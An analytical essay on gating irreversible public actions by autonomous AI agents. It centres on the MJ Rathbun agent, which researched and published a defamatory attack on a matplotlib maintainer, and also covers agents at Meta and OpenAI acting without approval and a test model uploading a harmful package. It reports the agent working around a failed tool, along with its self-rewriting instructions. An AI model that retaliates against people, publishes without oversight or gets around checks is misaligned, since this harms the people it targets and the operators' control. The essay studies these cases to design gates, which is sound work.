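# Gating irreversible public actions by autonomous AI accounts

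## AI accounts that publish on their own

An autonomous AI account is an account on a public service through which an AI agent publishes under its own identity, without a person writing or sending each post. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a search or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. The software returns the result of each action to the model, which then chooses the next one. Autonomous AI accounts write blog posts, comment in discussions and submit code to software projects. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. A public action is any action whose result reaches people or systems outside the operator's control. A gate is any step that can stop, hold or change a public action before it takes effect.

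An autonomous AI account publishes text that nobody, including its operator, has seen, and nobody is present when it does so. From outside, it looks much the same as two older arrangements. Someone who asks an assistant such as ChatGPT for a draft still has to post the text themselves, so they have at least the chance to read it first. A scheduled bot publishes with nobody present, but somebody wrote its text or template in advance. For example, an account that posts a river's level every hour can post a wrong number, but it can't get much else wrong.

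In February 2026 one such account, called MJ Rathbun, published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The episode is better documented than most because the agent posted a log of its actions, the programmer wrote four long posts about what happened, and the operator eventually released the agent's instructions.

### The parts of an account

A language model produces text but cannot post it by itself. Posting is done by the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, credentials, memory and a schedule, and carries out its actions. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh, ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that OpenClaw had already reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers, where it uses a mix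 of commercial and open-source models. Part of its appeal, he wrote, is that people can start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has been doing. No central company can switch the agents off. Moltbook, a social media platform exclusively for AI agents, appeared at about the same time, and MJ Rathbun had an account there, as PC Gamer reported in *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

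OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions in a plain text file called SOUL.md, which the model reads at the start of each session. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened* quotes the default version, which includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The default also recommends having opinions and being resourceful before asking. MJ Rathbun's file was sharper. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces it in full. It addressed the agent as "a scientific programming God" and urged it to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and "Don't stand down." It listed two prohibitions under the heading "The Only Real Rule", against being an asshole and against leaking private material, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The file had no rule about publishing,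 and it mentioned asking for help only for when the agent was stuck. It also allowed the agent to rewrite the file if it told the user.

The operator rotated the account between models from several providers, so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity. Any monitoring a provider did could cover only part of it.

Tools are the commands that the harness will run at the model's request, and credentials are the passwords and keys that make outside services accept those commands. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and a command-line program for GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep and discuss their code. It ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the operator's real one. This protected the operator's files but nobody else, because the agent could still reach public services. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum for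 programmers, learned from running a coding agent in a loop to treat credentials as the part that matters. When given simple requests to write software libraries, the agent tried to upload them to npm and PyPI, two public registries from which other programmers install code. During a book project, it started preparing emails to editors. The commenter has since kept all credentials out of the setup.

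On the operator's instructions, MJ Rathbun had set up cron jobs (tasks that a computer starts at fixed times) to check GitHub for mentions of itself, find new projects, commit code and propose changes. These jobs ran without anyone having to send it a message.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is the main plotting library for Python, with about 130 million downloads a month, and volunteers maintain it. Outsiders propose changes to the code by opening pull requests, which a maintainer merges or closes. Coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor contributions, at first from people who pasted in chatbot output. The maintainers responded by requiring any new code to have a human behind it who can show that they understand the change.

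Shambaugh had found a possible speed-up, written it up as an issue (a public to-do item), and labeled it as suitable for beginners. He said the write-up and benchmarks took him longer than the fix would have, but he wanted to give a newcomer an easy first contribution.

The agent MJ Rathbun took up the issue. According to its later log, *Two Hours of War* (2026), it found three places in the code where the faster operation was safe and measured a drop in running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. It submitted the change as pull request 31132. Shambaugh closed the request, a step he considered routine. In a two-line message, which the blogger DeepakNess reproduced, he explained that the agent's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors.

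About 30 minutes later, the agent commented in the same thread, "Judge the code, not the coder," and linked to a new post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Before writing the post, the agent had looked through Shambaugh's record and found that matplotlib had merged several of his optimisations, including one with a 25% gain. It accused him of hypocrisy on this basis. It also claimed that he felt threatened by the agent's code, was insecure, and was protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh found that the agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information about him, and that the post presented invented details as fact.

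In his third post, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh worked out the timing from the account's public activity, using a method a reader sent him. The account was active continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in, which puts it on Wednesday 11 February.

The agent's log followed the same day. It covers "the last two hours", from the pull request to what the agent called a public battle. The agent put the blog post under the heading "Counterattack" and listed "Made it a permanent public record" among its accomplishments and "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among its lessons. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded and to document future incidents.

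The agent then apologized in a post also dated 11 February. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves the text, which begins, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer." The agent called its earlier response personal and unfair, accepted that maintainers have good reasons for limiting contributions, and promised to read a project's policies before contributing. On 12 February, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the account was still busy across a whole set of open-source projects and still blogging about them.

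Shambaugh published his first account that day, while the attack was still online. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the GitHub thread. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then ran an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. His blog blocks AI scrapers, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made the quotations up. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that an AI tool had produced the quotations.

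In further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code even if a human had submitted it.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. He called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. "On a day-to-day basis, I do very little guidance," he wrote. His messages to the agent were mostly like "What code did you fix?", "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want." He said he had not asked for the attack or read it before the agent published it, and that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it to act more professionally. He apologised to Shambaugh. He left the agent running for six days after the attack, and The Decoder found no explanation for this. The account has since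 become inactive, and Shambaugh has asked GitHub to keep it up as a public record.

### How far the agent acted alone

Anyone could check the pull request, the comments, and the posts and their timing, but not what passed between the operator and the agent. The AI Incident Database, on its *OpenClaw* page, lists the case with the word "Allegedly" in the title. The only accounts of the private exchanges come from an anonymous operator, who has good reason to appear uninvolved, and from the agent, whose remarks about its own history are poor evidence. In one later comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh advised against giving the comment much weight.

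Shambaugh treats the 59 hours of activity as good evidence of autonomy. They are good evidence for the account as a whole, because no one person sits at a keyboard at regular intervals through three nights. But a person could have typed one message in the eighth hour, and the activity data would look the same. Shambaugh also plotted activity by time of day but learned little from it, because so much of what the agent did was in reply to other people and followed their waking hours.

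The instructions matter somewhat more. Before the operator released the agent's instruction file, Shambaugh had suggested that an agent could attack without being ordered to. A description such as "scientific coding specialist", added to OpenClaw's default lines about opinions and resourcefulness, might lead it to treat a rejection as a blow to its identity. The released file was close to this guess. It contains no order to retaliate and none of the usual tricks for getting a model past its safety training. It is not known who wrote its most combative lines. In a passage quoted by a Hacker News commenter, the operator wrote that he could not tell which version of the model had introduced or modified "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech. He assumed that the file had gradually changed after he connected the agent to Moltbook. A dated history of the file might show who wrote these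 lines, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward.

Some readers doubted that the agent had acted on its own. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but added that it is trivial to prompt such an agent to do this while keeping full control of it. Shambaugh had pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a piece when someone asks through their websites. A commenter under his post replied that nobody would ask in those words; they would ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination. This objection is fair, and it makes a model's refusals weaker evidence about whether an operator asked for the piece. In his fourth post, which Slashdot excerpted, Shambaugh put the chance that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. He thought it most likely that the agent had researched, written and uploaded the piece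 on its own, and that the operator was too curious to shut it down once the piece went viral.

Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters whether the operator wanted the attack, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. This seems right for the target, but the operator's intent matters a good deal to anyone choosing a gate. If he wanted the attack, requiring him to approve each post would have changed nothing, and only a check outside his control could have stopped it. If he simply wasn't looking, one glance at the draft might have been enough. The operator's account suggests he wasn't looking, but he watched the reaction for six days and left the agent running, so he would not have been an ideal reviewer.

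### From prompt to public page

Four kinds of gate can stand between such an agent and its readers. The first is the agent's own restraint, where the model declines to write or send a post because of its training or instructions. The second is an automated check, which is software outside the model that inspects a post or command and blocks, changes or allows it. The third is a delay, or hold, which is a fixed period between the decision to publish and publication, during which the operator or a program can cancel the post. The fourth is human review, where a person reads the finished post and decides whether to publish it.

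The log gives most of the commands behind the attack, so we can see where each gate would have fitted. The sequence probably began when one of the timed jobs picked up the news that Shambaugh had closed the pull request. The harness would then have passed the model a prompt containing the instruction file, notes from earlier sessions and the news. At this point the model has produced only a reply, so restraint is the only gate available.

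The model next requested Shambaugh's GitHub profile, then a search of his contributions to matplotlib. These commands appear in the log under the label "Research the target". They only read public data, and nobody outside could have noticed them, but an automated check on commands could have. It would be reasonable for such a check to flag an agent that starts collecting material on a man who has just refused it.

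Then the agent wrote the post and saved it as a file in two formats. While the file stayed on the operator's machine, it could have been deleted with no harm done. The model could have stopped there on its own. At this stage, software could also have scanned the full text, which named a private individual and included guesses about his state of mind.

Publication took three commands, which appear on consecutive lines of the log. `git add` and `git commit` record the new file on the local machine. `git push` sends it to GitHub, whose Pages service turns it into a public web page. A hold or a human review belongs immediately before the push, because afterwards the operator can take the page down but cannot recall what people have already read or copied. According to the operator, nobody looked at the post between the commit and the push.

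The agent then took a second public action by commenting in matplotlib's thread, where it tagged Shambaugh by name and shared the link with people who had never heard of MJ Rathbun's blog. A gate on blog posts alone would have let through the comment, which included the accusation of prejudice, while a gate on comments alone would have left the attack online, though with far fewer readers. The agent deleted its first comment and replaced it because the link was in the wrong format.

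Whether any of these gates would hold depends on where the credentials are stored. When the `gh` command that controls GitHub failed to run, the agent found the program's full path on the disk and ran it from there. An agent that can do this will also bypass a check in one approved "publish" function if the same machine holds keys that let it push directly. The safer design gives the keys only to the gate, so the agent can publish only by sending it a request.

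Human review did gate the agent's code that day. A pull request is public once opened, but the change reaches matplotlib's users only if a maintainer reads and approves it, and Shambaugh did not approve this one. The agent could post to the blog and the comment thread without anyone's approval.

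## What makes a published post irreversible

A post is reversible only if someone can remove its effects. Whoever controls a post can usually delete it in seconds. Deletion stops new readers from finding it there, but doesn't affect the people who have already read it, the copies others have made, or what readers have done because of it.

This is a matter of degree, so it helps to have a number. The recoverable share, written r, is the fraction of a post's harm that later deletion or correction can remove. Correction here covers anything that counters the post's effects, such as a retraction, a message to someone who read it, or undoing a change that a reader made on its advice. Let H be the harm the post would do if nobody ever responded, and H(t) the harm it does if the operator responds at time t as well as circumstances allow. Then

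r(t) = 1 − H(t) / H

A public action is fully reversible when r is 1 and irreversible when r is close to 0. For most posts, r starts near 1 and falls towards 0 the longer they stay up.

Suppose a false post about someone would eventually reach 1,000 readers, each adding equally to the harm. If the operator deletes it after 600 people have read it, the other 400 never see it, so r is 0.4. If a correction then reaches 200 of the 600 and undoes half the effect on each, it removes as much harm as 100 readers would have added, and r rises to 0.5.

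Deleting a post can't undo the harm it has already done, and that harm grows with each new reader. Copies continue to bring in readers after the original is gone. MJ Rathbun published its attack using git, which keeps copies automatically. If the operator deletes a file, the old version normally stays in the project's history, and anyone who has downloaded the project has that history too. Decisions based on a post are even harder to reverse. An employer who reads a false accusation about a candidate and hires someone else won't dismiss the new employee when the truth comes out.

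Before publication, nobody knows whether a post will do harm or how soon anyone would notice, so the r used to decide whether to stop a post must be an estimate. It is the share of the harm from a harmful post that could still be recovered by the time the operator was likely to respond. That share is much lower for an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who left the agent running for six days after the attack, than for someone who reads every post within a minute.

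### Harmful, destructive, external and high-impact actions

Irreversible actions are easy to confuse with four other kinds. A harmful action leaves someone worse off. A destructive action deletes or overwrites something. An external action reaches beyond the operator's own systems, and a high-impact action affects many people or a lot of money. These properties often occur together, but no single one is necessary or sufficient for an action to be irreversible.

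| What the agent does | Irreversible | Harmful | Destructive | External | High-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells one person how a film ends, because they asked | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Closes a hundred valid bug reports in a small project, which a maintainer reopens the same day | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deletes a folder that is also in last night's backup | No | No | Yes | No | No |
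| Wipes the only copy of the operator's family photos | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gives a busy website a new layout, then switches it back | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Nothing can make the person in the first row forget the ending, but learning it caused no harm, so there is nothing to recover and r is undefined.

"Destructive" is the most misleading of these words for publishing, which adds content rather than deleting it. The command that put MJ Rathbun's attack online created a page, so software that asks for confirmation only before deletions would have let it through.

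The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describes two incidents at the company that show how a post can be harder to undo than a deletion. In February 2026, an employee asked an OpenClaw agent to sort through her inbox, and it deleted emails without permission. Mail programs often keep deleted messages in a trash folder for some weeks. In March, a different agent posted an answer on an internal forum, which set off a major security alert even though the post deleted nothing.

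A rule that gated "external" actions would be too broad. It would stop an agent from booking a restaurant table, even though the agent could cancel the booking a minute later.

### Hard cases

If an agent deletes a post ten seconds after publishing it, before anyone has seen it, then r is 1 and the post was reversible, however bad it was. But the operator can rarely be sure nobody saw it, because many services send out copies immediately. GitHub, for example, emails new comments to people who follow a thread and have asked for email. MJ Rathbun deleted its first comment in the matplotlib thread to fix a link, but the original had probably already reached some inboxes.

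A wiki keeps every version of a page, so anyone can restore the earlier text. If an agent puts a wrong date in an article about a medieval king, r is close to 1, because the error affects only people who read the page before it is corrected. If the agent adds someone's home address, r is much lower. Restoring the earlier text leaves the address in the page's public history until an administrator hides it, and anyone who has noted it down still has it. Both edits are the same kind of action and both can be reverted, so r depends on the kind of harm as well as the kind of action.

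A private email counts as a public action even when only one person reads it. The sender usually can't delete it once it has arrived, but knows exactly who received it. If an agent emails a customer the wrong delivery date, a second email will undo nearly all the harm if it arrives before the customer takes the day off work. A blog post is easy to delete, but the operator doesn't know who needs the correction. If an email leaks a secret, the sender can neither delete it nor usefully correct it.

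In the March incident at Meta, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on the company's internal forum. Internal documents seen by The Information show that the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could open company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Because the forum was internal, the post counts as a public action only if we treat the engineer, not Meta, as the operator, but the harm was the same either way.

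Once the employee had followed the advice, deleting the post would have achieved nothing. Somebody had to find and fix the access problem, which seems to have happened in time. A Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled", and Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Closing the access would not have brought back a copied file, so although r was probably high, that was only because nobody happened to copy anything during those two hours.

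Meta's spokesperson argued that the agent had only answered a question, that a footer marked the answer as coming from a bot, and that the engineer who acted on it could have prevented the incident with further checks. Meta's internal report also mentioned other, unspecified problems that contributed. These points spread the blame, but the engineer followed the answer despite knowing that it came from a bot. Text usually does harm through a reader's decision, so an operator can't count on readers to check.

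On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that in 53 cases the agents had posted images that users had put into ChatGPT to image-hosting sites, under unlisted links. These users had not opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI had removed most of the images with the hosting companies' help and was still trying to remove the rest. *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (The Brussels Times, 2026) adds that it was unclear whether the 53 cases meant 53 images or 53 users, some of whom might have uploaded several.

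Most of these posts are gone, but we can't infer r from that. Anyone who has an unlisted link can open it, though strangers are unlikely to come across it. If nobody opened a link before the host removed the image, r for that image is close to 1. If somebody saved a copy, r is close to 0. The hosts' access records might show which case applies. A correction can't help, because the harm of a leaked photo doesn't come from anything false in it.

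Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reported that OpenAI strips account details from such data before training and says it can't link the images back to accounts. This gives users some protection if a stranger finds a picture, but it also means OpenAI can't warn the people concerned, who might have wanted to ask a site to remove the images. The company declined to give dates for the uploads or to confirm whether any real people appeared in the pictures. OpenAI's agents also reposted public information from the SEC, the US financial regulator, elsewhere online. Those copies may be just as hard to recall, but they did no obvious harm.

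### What a correction can undo

The operator can try to correct what readers of a false post believe, but psychologists have studied such corrections for decades and found that they only partly work. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* defines the continued influence effect as the way information that people first took as true keeps affecting their memory, reasoning and decisions after an explicit retraction.

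*Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes the standard experiment, which has two groups. One group reads material that includes a false claim and later reads a correction. The other reads the same material without the claim. The correction typically doesn't bring the first group's beliefs or attitudes fully back in line with those of the second.

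This design can show that r is below 1 for the people in the experiment, but not how far below. To measure r, researchers need a third group that reads the false claim and gets no correction. Suppose that people who never saw an accusation rate its target at 70 out of 100, people who saw it without a correction give 40, and people who saw both give 64. The accusation lowered the rating by 30 points and the correction restored 24 of them, so r is 0.8.

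The most relevant evidence on attacks against a named person is *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), which tested whether a false claim about someone still affects people's impression of them after a retraction. In all three experiments, each with different false claims, a single negative claim strongly damaged that impression. After the retraction, one experiment found a small lasting effect and the other two found none. A meta-analysis of the three was inconclusive.

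These results are encouraging for someone in Scott Shambaugh's position, because readers who see a clear retraction may come to think of the target much as they did before. But an experimenter can show the retraction to every participant, and nobody can do that for the readers of a blog. The total effect of a correction is roughly the share of readers it reaches multiplied by the share of the harm it undoes in each, so a correction that undoes 90% of the harm but reaches one reader in ten undoes only 9% overall. Most of the commenters who sided with MJ Rathbun had come straight from a link to its blog.

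How much a correction achieves also depends on factors such as how often people met the information, how credible the source was and when the correction came (*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, 2025). Repetition matters especially for an account that posts around the clock. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024) sets out the usual explanation, which is that the false claim and its correction both stay in memory and compete. Repetition makes the claim feel familiar, and people who have forgotten where they heard it, or that someone corrected it, may take familiarity for truth. An agent that posts an accusation on its blog, links to it in a comment and mentions it again the next day therefore lowers r each time, even if all three posts have the same readers.

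A correction can add to the problem if it repeats the false claim, and it can fail if it leaves a gap in the explanation. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* (2024), people explain events as a chain of causes, and if a correction removes one link without replacing it, they tend to fall back on the false one. For example, the correction "Shambaugh was not protecting his territory" leaves readers wondering why he rejected the code. A better correction would explain that he had set the task aside for human beginners.

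Someone who had read only the attack would have learned from MJ Rathbun's apology that the agent was sorry, but not necessarily which of the attack's claims were invented.

### Readers that are machines

Software reads much of what appears online before any person does, and some of that software acts on what it finds. In a cybersecurity test in 2026, a Claude model made by Anthropic uploaded a harmful package to the public registry PyPI. The test was supposed to have no internet access, but the people who set it up had left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package during the hour or so before the registry's security system automatically removed it.

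One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to inspect them. The model had no information that the company existed, but it ended up with access to one of the company's databases. Anthropic gave the same count in a longer analysis that September.

An hour is quick by the standards of online moderation. Removal protected everyone who would have installed the package later, but did nothing for the 15 systems that had already run it. If the package had stayed up for a day and systems had kept installing it at the same rate, it would have reached 360. Removal after an hour would have prevented 345 of those installations, for an r of about 0.96. The rate is only a guess, but the example shows that serious harm can remain even when r is very high, so an operator needs to know how much harm is left as well as r.

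Anthropic did not notice the upload until late July, when it searched 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The review found break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic could reach only two of them at first, and neither had detected anything. If removal had depended on the operator, the package would have stayed up much longer. Some machines ran the package within the hour and another took it down, so automated systems can raise r as well as lower it.

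Other automated systems that read posts do less immediate damage but retain the content for longer. A search engine stores a copy of a page's text and may keep showing an extract after the page is gone, until its crawler returns. Web archives deliberately keep dated copies. Developers of language models collect pages in bulk for training, and deleting a page does not remove what a trained model has already learned from it.

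AI agents can also pass a claim on. An agent that looks someone up may save a summary in its notes and use it weeks later without reopening the source. If it then publishes something based on that summary, the claim appears on another page, with a different owner and no link to any correction. This process can introduce errors, such as the invented quotations in Ars Technica's article.

The psychology of corrections doesn't apply to machine readers. A search engine can completely replace its old copy of a page, which people apparently can't do with a belief, but only if it revisits the page. A retraction doesn't help a scanner that has already run a package. So for machine readers, r depends mostly on whether the machine checks again before it acts.

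### How many agent actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible. The estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. A tool call is a single request from the model to run a tool, for instance to edit a file or send a message. Claude classified each call based on the instructions and conversation that came with it, and about 8,000 appeared irreversible.

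Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. This suggests a simpler test than r: whether the agent can take back the action itself. Many of those emails would still have a high r, because a second email could correct the mistake. But the test could miss an action that looks reversible but isn't. The same upload command can harmlessly back up a private project or irreversibly publish an attack, and a classifier that sees one call at a time may not be able to distinguish them.

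The way Anthropic drew the sample also keeps the figure low. An agent that edits files a hundred times and publishes once adds a hundred reversible calls and one irreversible call, and software engineering made up nearly half of all calls. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 125 calls in a session will take about one irreversible action on average. MJ Rathbun's attack likewise consisted of several steps that the operator could have undone, followed by one command that made the post public.

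Anthropic couldn't tell whether a given call was a real action or part of a test, and thought that many of the most alarming ones were tests. The data cover only its own models, from late 2025 to early 2026. The share of irreversible actions is surely well above 0.8% for an account that mainly publishes posts.

Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk of each call from 1 to 10. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, while putting bug fixes into live web applications averaged 3.6. Nobody can unsend a reminder, but engineers can usually roll back a faulty fix. A gate based only on the risk score would therefore apply stricter checks to the fixes than to the reminders. That may be reasonable, since a wrong reminder rarely matters, but the score doesn't measure how much of the harm would last.

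Anthropic points out that a single error can have significant consequences even when risky actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 8 of them irreversible, and each action has a 1% chance of an error that does 100 units of harm. If r, the share of harm that can be undone, is 0.99 for the 992 reversible actions, their expected lasting harm is about 10 units. If r is 0.1 for the 8 irreversible actions, their expected lasting harm is about 7 units, or 42% of the total. That share rises to 88% if an error in public does ten times as much harm as an error in a private file.

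## Who answers for what an AI account publishes

Some of the harm that remains after a post is deleted can be reduced only if someone corrects the record or pays for the damage. It is clear who should do this when a person writes a blog, but when an AI agent publishes under its own name, the byline may not identify anyone a reader could contact or a court could summon.

### Four roles behind a byline

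A blogger composes the text, decides to publish it, takes the blame or praise from readers, and has to pay or print a correction if she gets something wrong. In publishing, different people have long shared these four roles. For example, a ghostwriter composes a memoir that a celebrity signs, and a newspaper pays for its reporter's mistake. But a person or company still fills each role, and they have usually agreed in advance who does what.

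Some of the roles can be empty for an AI account. The table compares a personal blog with MJ Rathbun and with the X account of xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to other users' posts.

| Account | Composed the text | Decided to publish | Readers hold responsible | Has to pay or correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A personal blog | The blogger | The blogger | The blogger | The blogger |
| MJ Rathbun | A model, following a file of instructions | The agent, with no person looking | "MJ Rathbun" | An operator whose name is not public |
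| @grok on X | A model, answering a user | Software, automatically | Grok or xAI | xAI |

No person chose the words or approved the post for either AI account. The accounts differ mainly in the last column, because anyone with a complaint about Grok knows which company to sue.

Blame from readers restrains a human columnist, who can lose a career by inventing things. It does little to restrain an agent, because the operator can retire the name and start again under another. Scott Shambaugh, the target of MJ Rathbun's attack, made a related point in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, telling Weiss that an agent becomes a completely different entity if someone changes its core personality. An agent's name may also suggest a person who doesn't exist. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes an article in The Fix about Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter whose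 title has since changed from "Dr." to "AI Research Agent".

Finding someone to pay damages can take several court orders. Shambaugh explained that he would have to subpoena GitHub for the email address behind the account, then subpoena Google, and hope that this identified a person. The operator has come forward, but only anonymously.

Philosophers call this kind of problem a responsibility gap. The system acts too independently for a person to be held responsible for its actions, but it can't bear responsibility itself. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce such statements. It suggests that the second may suit cases like MJ Rathbun's better, since no human decided what the agent would say.

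### Defamation when nobody read the post

In American law, libel is a false statement of fact, usually in writing, that damages the reputation of a person or company. The person suing often also has to prove fault, as the law professor Eugene Volokh explained on Lawfare. A public figure must show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A private individual who can prove a loss may only have to show negligence.

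An operator who never read a post didn't know it was false. He did know that language models sometimes make things up, but a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, suggests that this general knowledge is not actual malice. That changes if the target sends compelling evidence that a particular claim is false and the company could fix the problem but doesn't.

Under American law, an operator has a reason not to review an AI account's accusations against public figures, because a reviewer who doubts an accusation and lets it through is easier to sue than an operator who never saw it. The operator does have a reason to review accusations against private individuals, since a jury may well find it careless to let a program publish them unchecked.

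The American cases so far mostly concern chatbots and search summaries. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely said the complaint accused radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. According to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, the court ruled against him because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and Walters had shown neither negligence nor harm.

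The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google, saying its AI tools falsely told people that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The judge held that Starbuck must eventually prove that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, since attributing malice to Google as a whole isn't enough. Starbuck had written twice to Google's legal department before the 22 statements he is suing over. The judge thought it possible that the letters identified those statements and reached people who could have acted but didn't.

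The bar was low enough that the judge accepted, for now, a claim that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, although its other statements were allegedly made up. Google also argued that it warns users about errors, but the judge put off that question because the warnings were not in evidence. Another plaintiff, James Keene, likewise relies on earlier complaints. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's search summaries kept describing him falsely long after he told the company.

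Someone attacked by an anonymous account may have nowhere to send prior notice. They can reply to the agent, but if only the agent reads the complaint, the operator may not count as knowing about it. In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann asks whether software can know anything at all, and points out that lawyers need not wait for philosophers to agree, since the law already treats corporations as capable of defamation. Under the rule in Starbuck's case, though, a plaintiff would still have to find a human who knew. MJ Rathbun's operator might qualify, at least for the days after the attack, because he says the agent told him about the negative feedback.

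Since January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows a defendant to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but that argument is harder to make now that an OpenClaw agent has publicly attacked someone.

Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, probably won't help an operator either. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, a July 2026 discussion with Volokh, argues that the law offers no protection for AI-generated content. GitHub would probably still be protected, because it only hosted MJ Rathbun's page.

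Courts elsewhere give less weight to what the operator knew. The closest case to an autonomous AI account comes from Germany. In August 2025, Grok told a user on X that Campact, a campaigning organisation, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary. Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) issued a preliminary injunction against repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Without asking whether anyone at the company had read the post, the court held xAI responsible as the operator of the account, because presenting the statements there had made them xAI's own.

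A Munich court ruled similarly in 2026 on Google's AI search summaries. According to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because only Google has influence over what its AI writes. Google has said it will appeal, as Security Management reported.

Canadian law doesn't require proof of carelessness or intent either. In *When AI Speaks for Itself*, the lawyers Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026) think Canadian courts could hold people liable if they give an autonomous agent goals or rules that make disparaging posts more likely. "Don't stand down" in MJ Rathbun's instructions looks like such a rule. Their view is a forecast, but a Canadian tribunal has already held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot.

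Even a generous defamation law would cover only some of the harm a gate is meant to prevent. It wouldn't help someone whose home address an agent publishes, because the address is true. Shambaugh doesn't think the attack on him was libellous. He told Weiss that some of it was untrue, but that the untrue parts were not materially defaming.

### Labels and human review in EU law

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, even if nobody has complained. Disclosure is not required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

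The European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly in guidelines approved on 20 July 2026. The term covers both facts and opinions about politics, health, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The rule applies to an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media page, but not to a fantasy novel. Private emails and posts on a company's internal network are not "published", so the rule would not have applied to the wrong answer an agent posted on Meta's internal forum.

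The guidelines require somebody with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. A spell-check, a quick approval, or review by another AI doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the human has signed off, the exemption lapses. For agents, this means the reviewer must approve an exact text and the harness must publish it unchanged, because any edits the agent makes after approval are unreviewed.

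The Commission also expects whoever holds editorial responsibility to publish their identity and contact details where readers can easily find them. An operator who stays anonymous therefore can't use the exemption, even if he reads every post carefully.

But under Article 50(4), he can publish without any human review if he labels the text as AI-generated, and an account that already presents itself as an AI gives up little by doing so. Each text needs a label that readers will see by the time they first encounter it, so a line on the account's profile may not be enough for someone who follows a direct link to a post.

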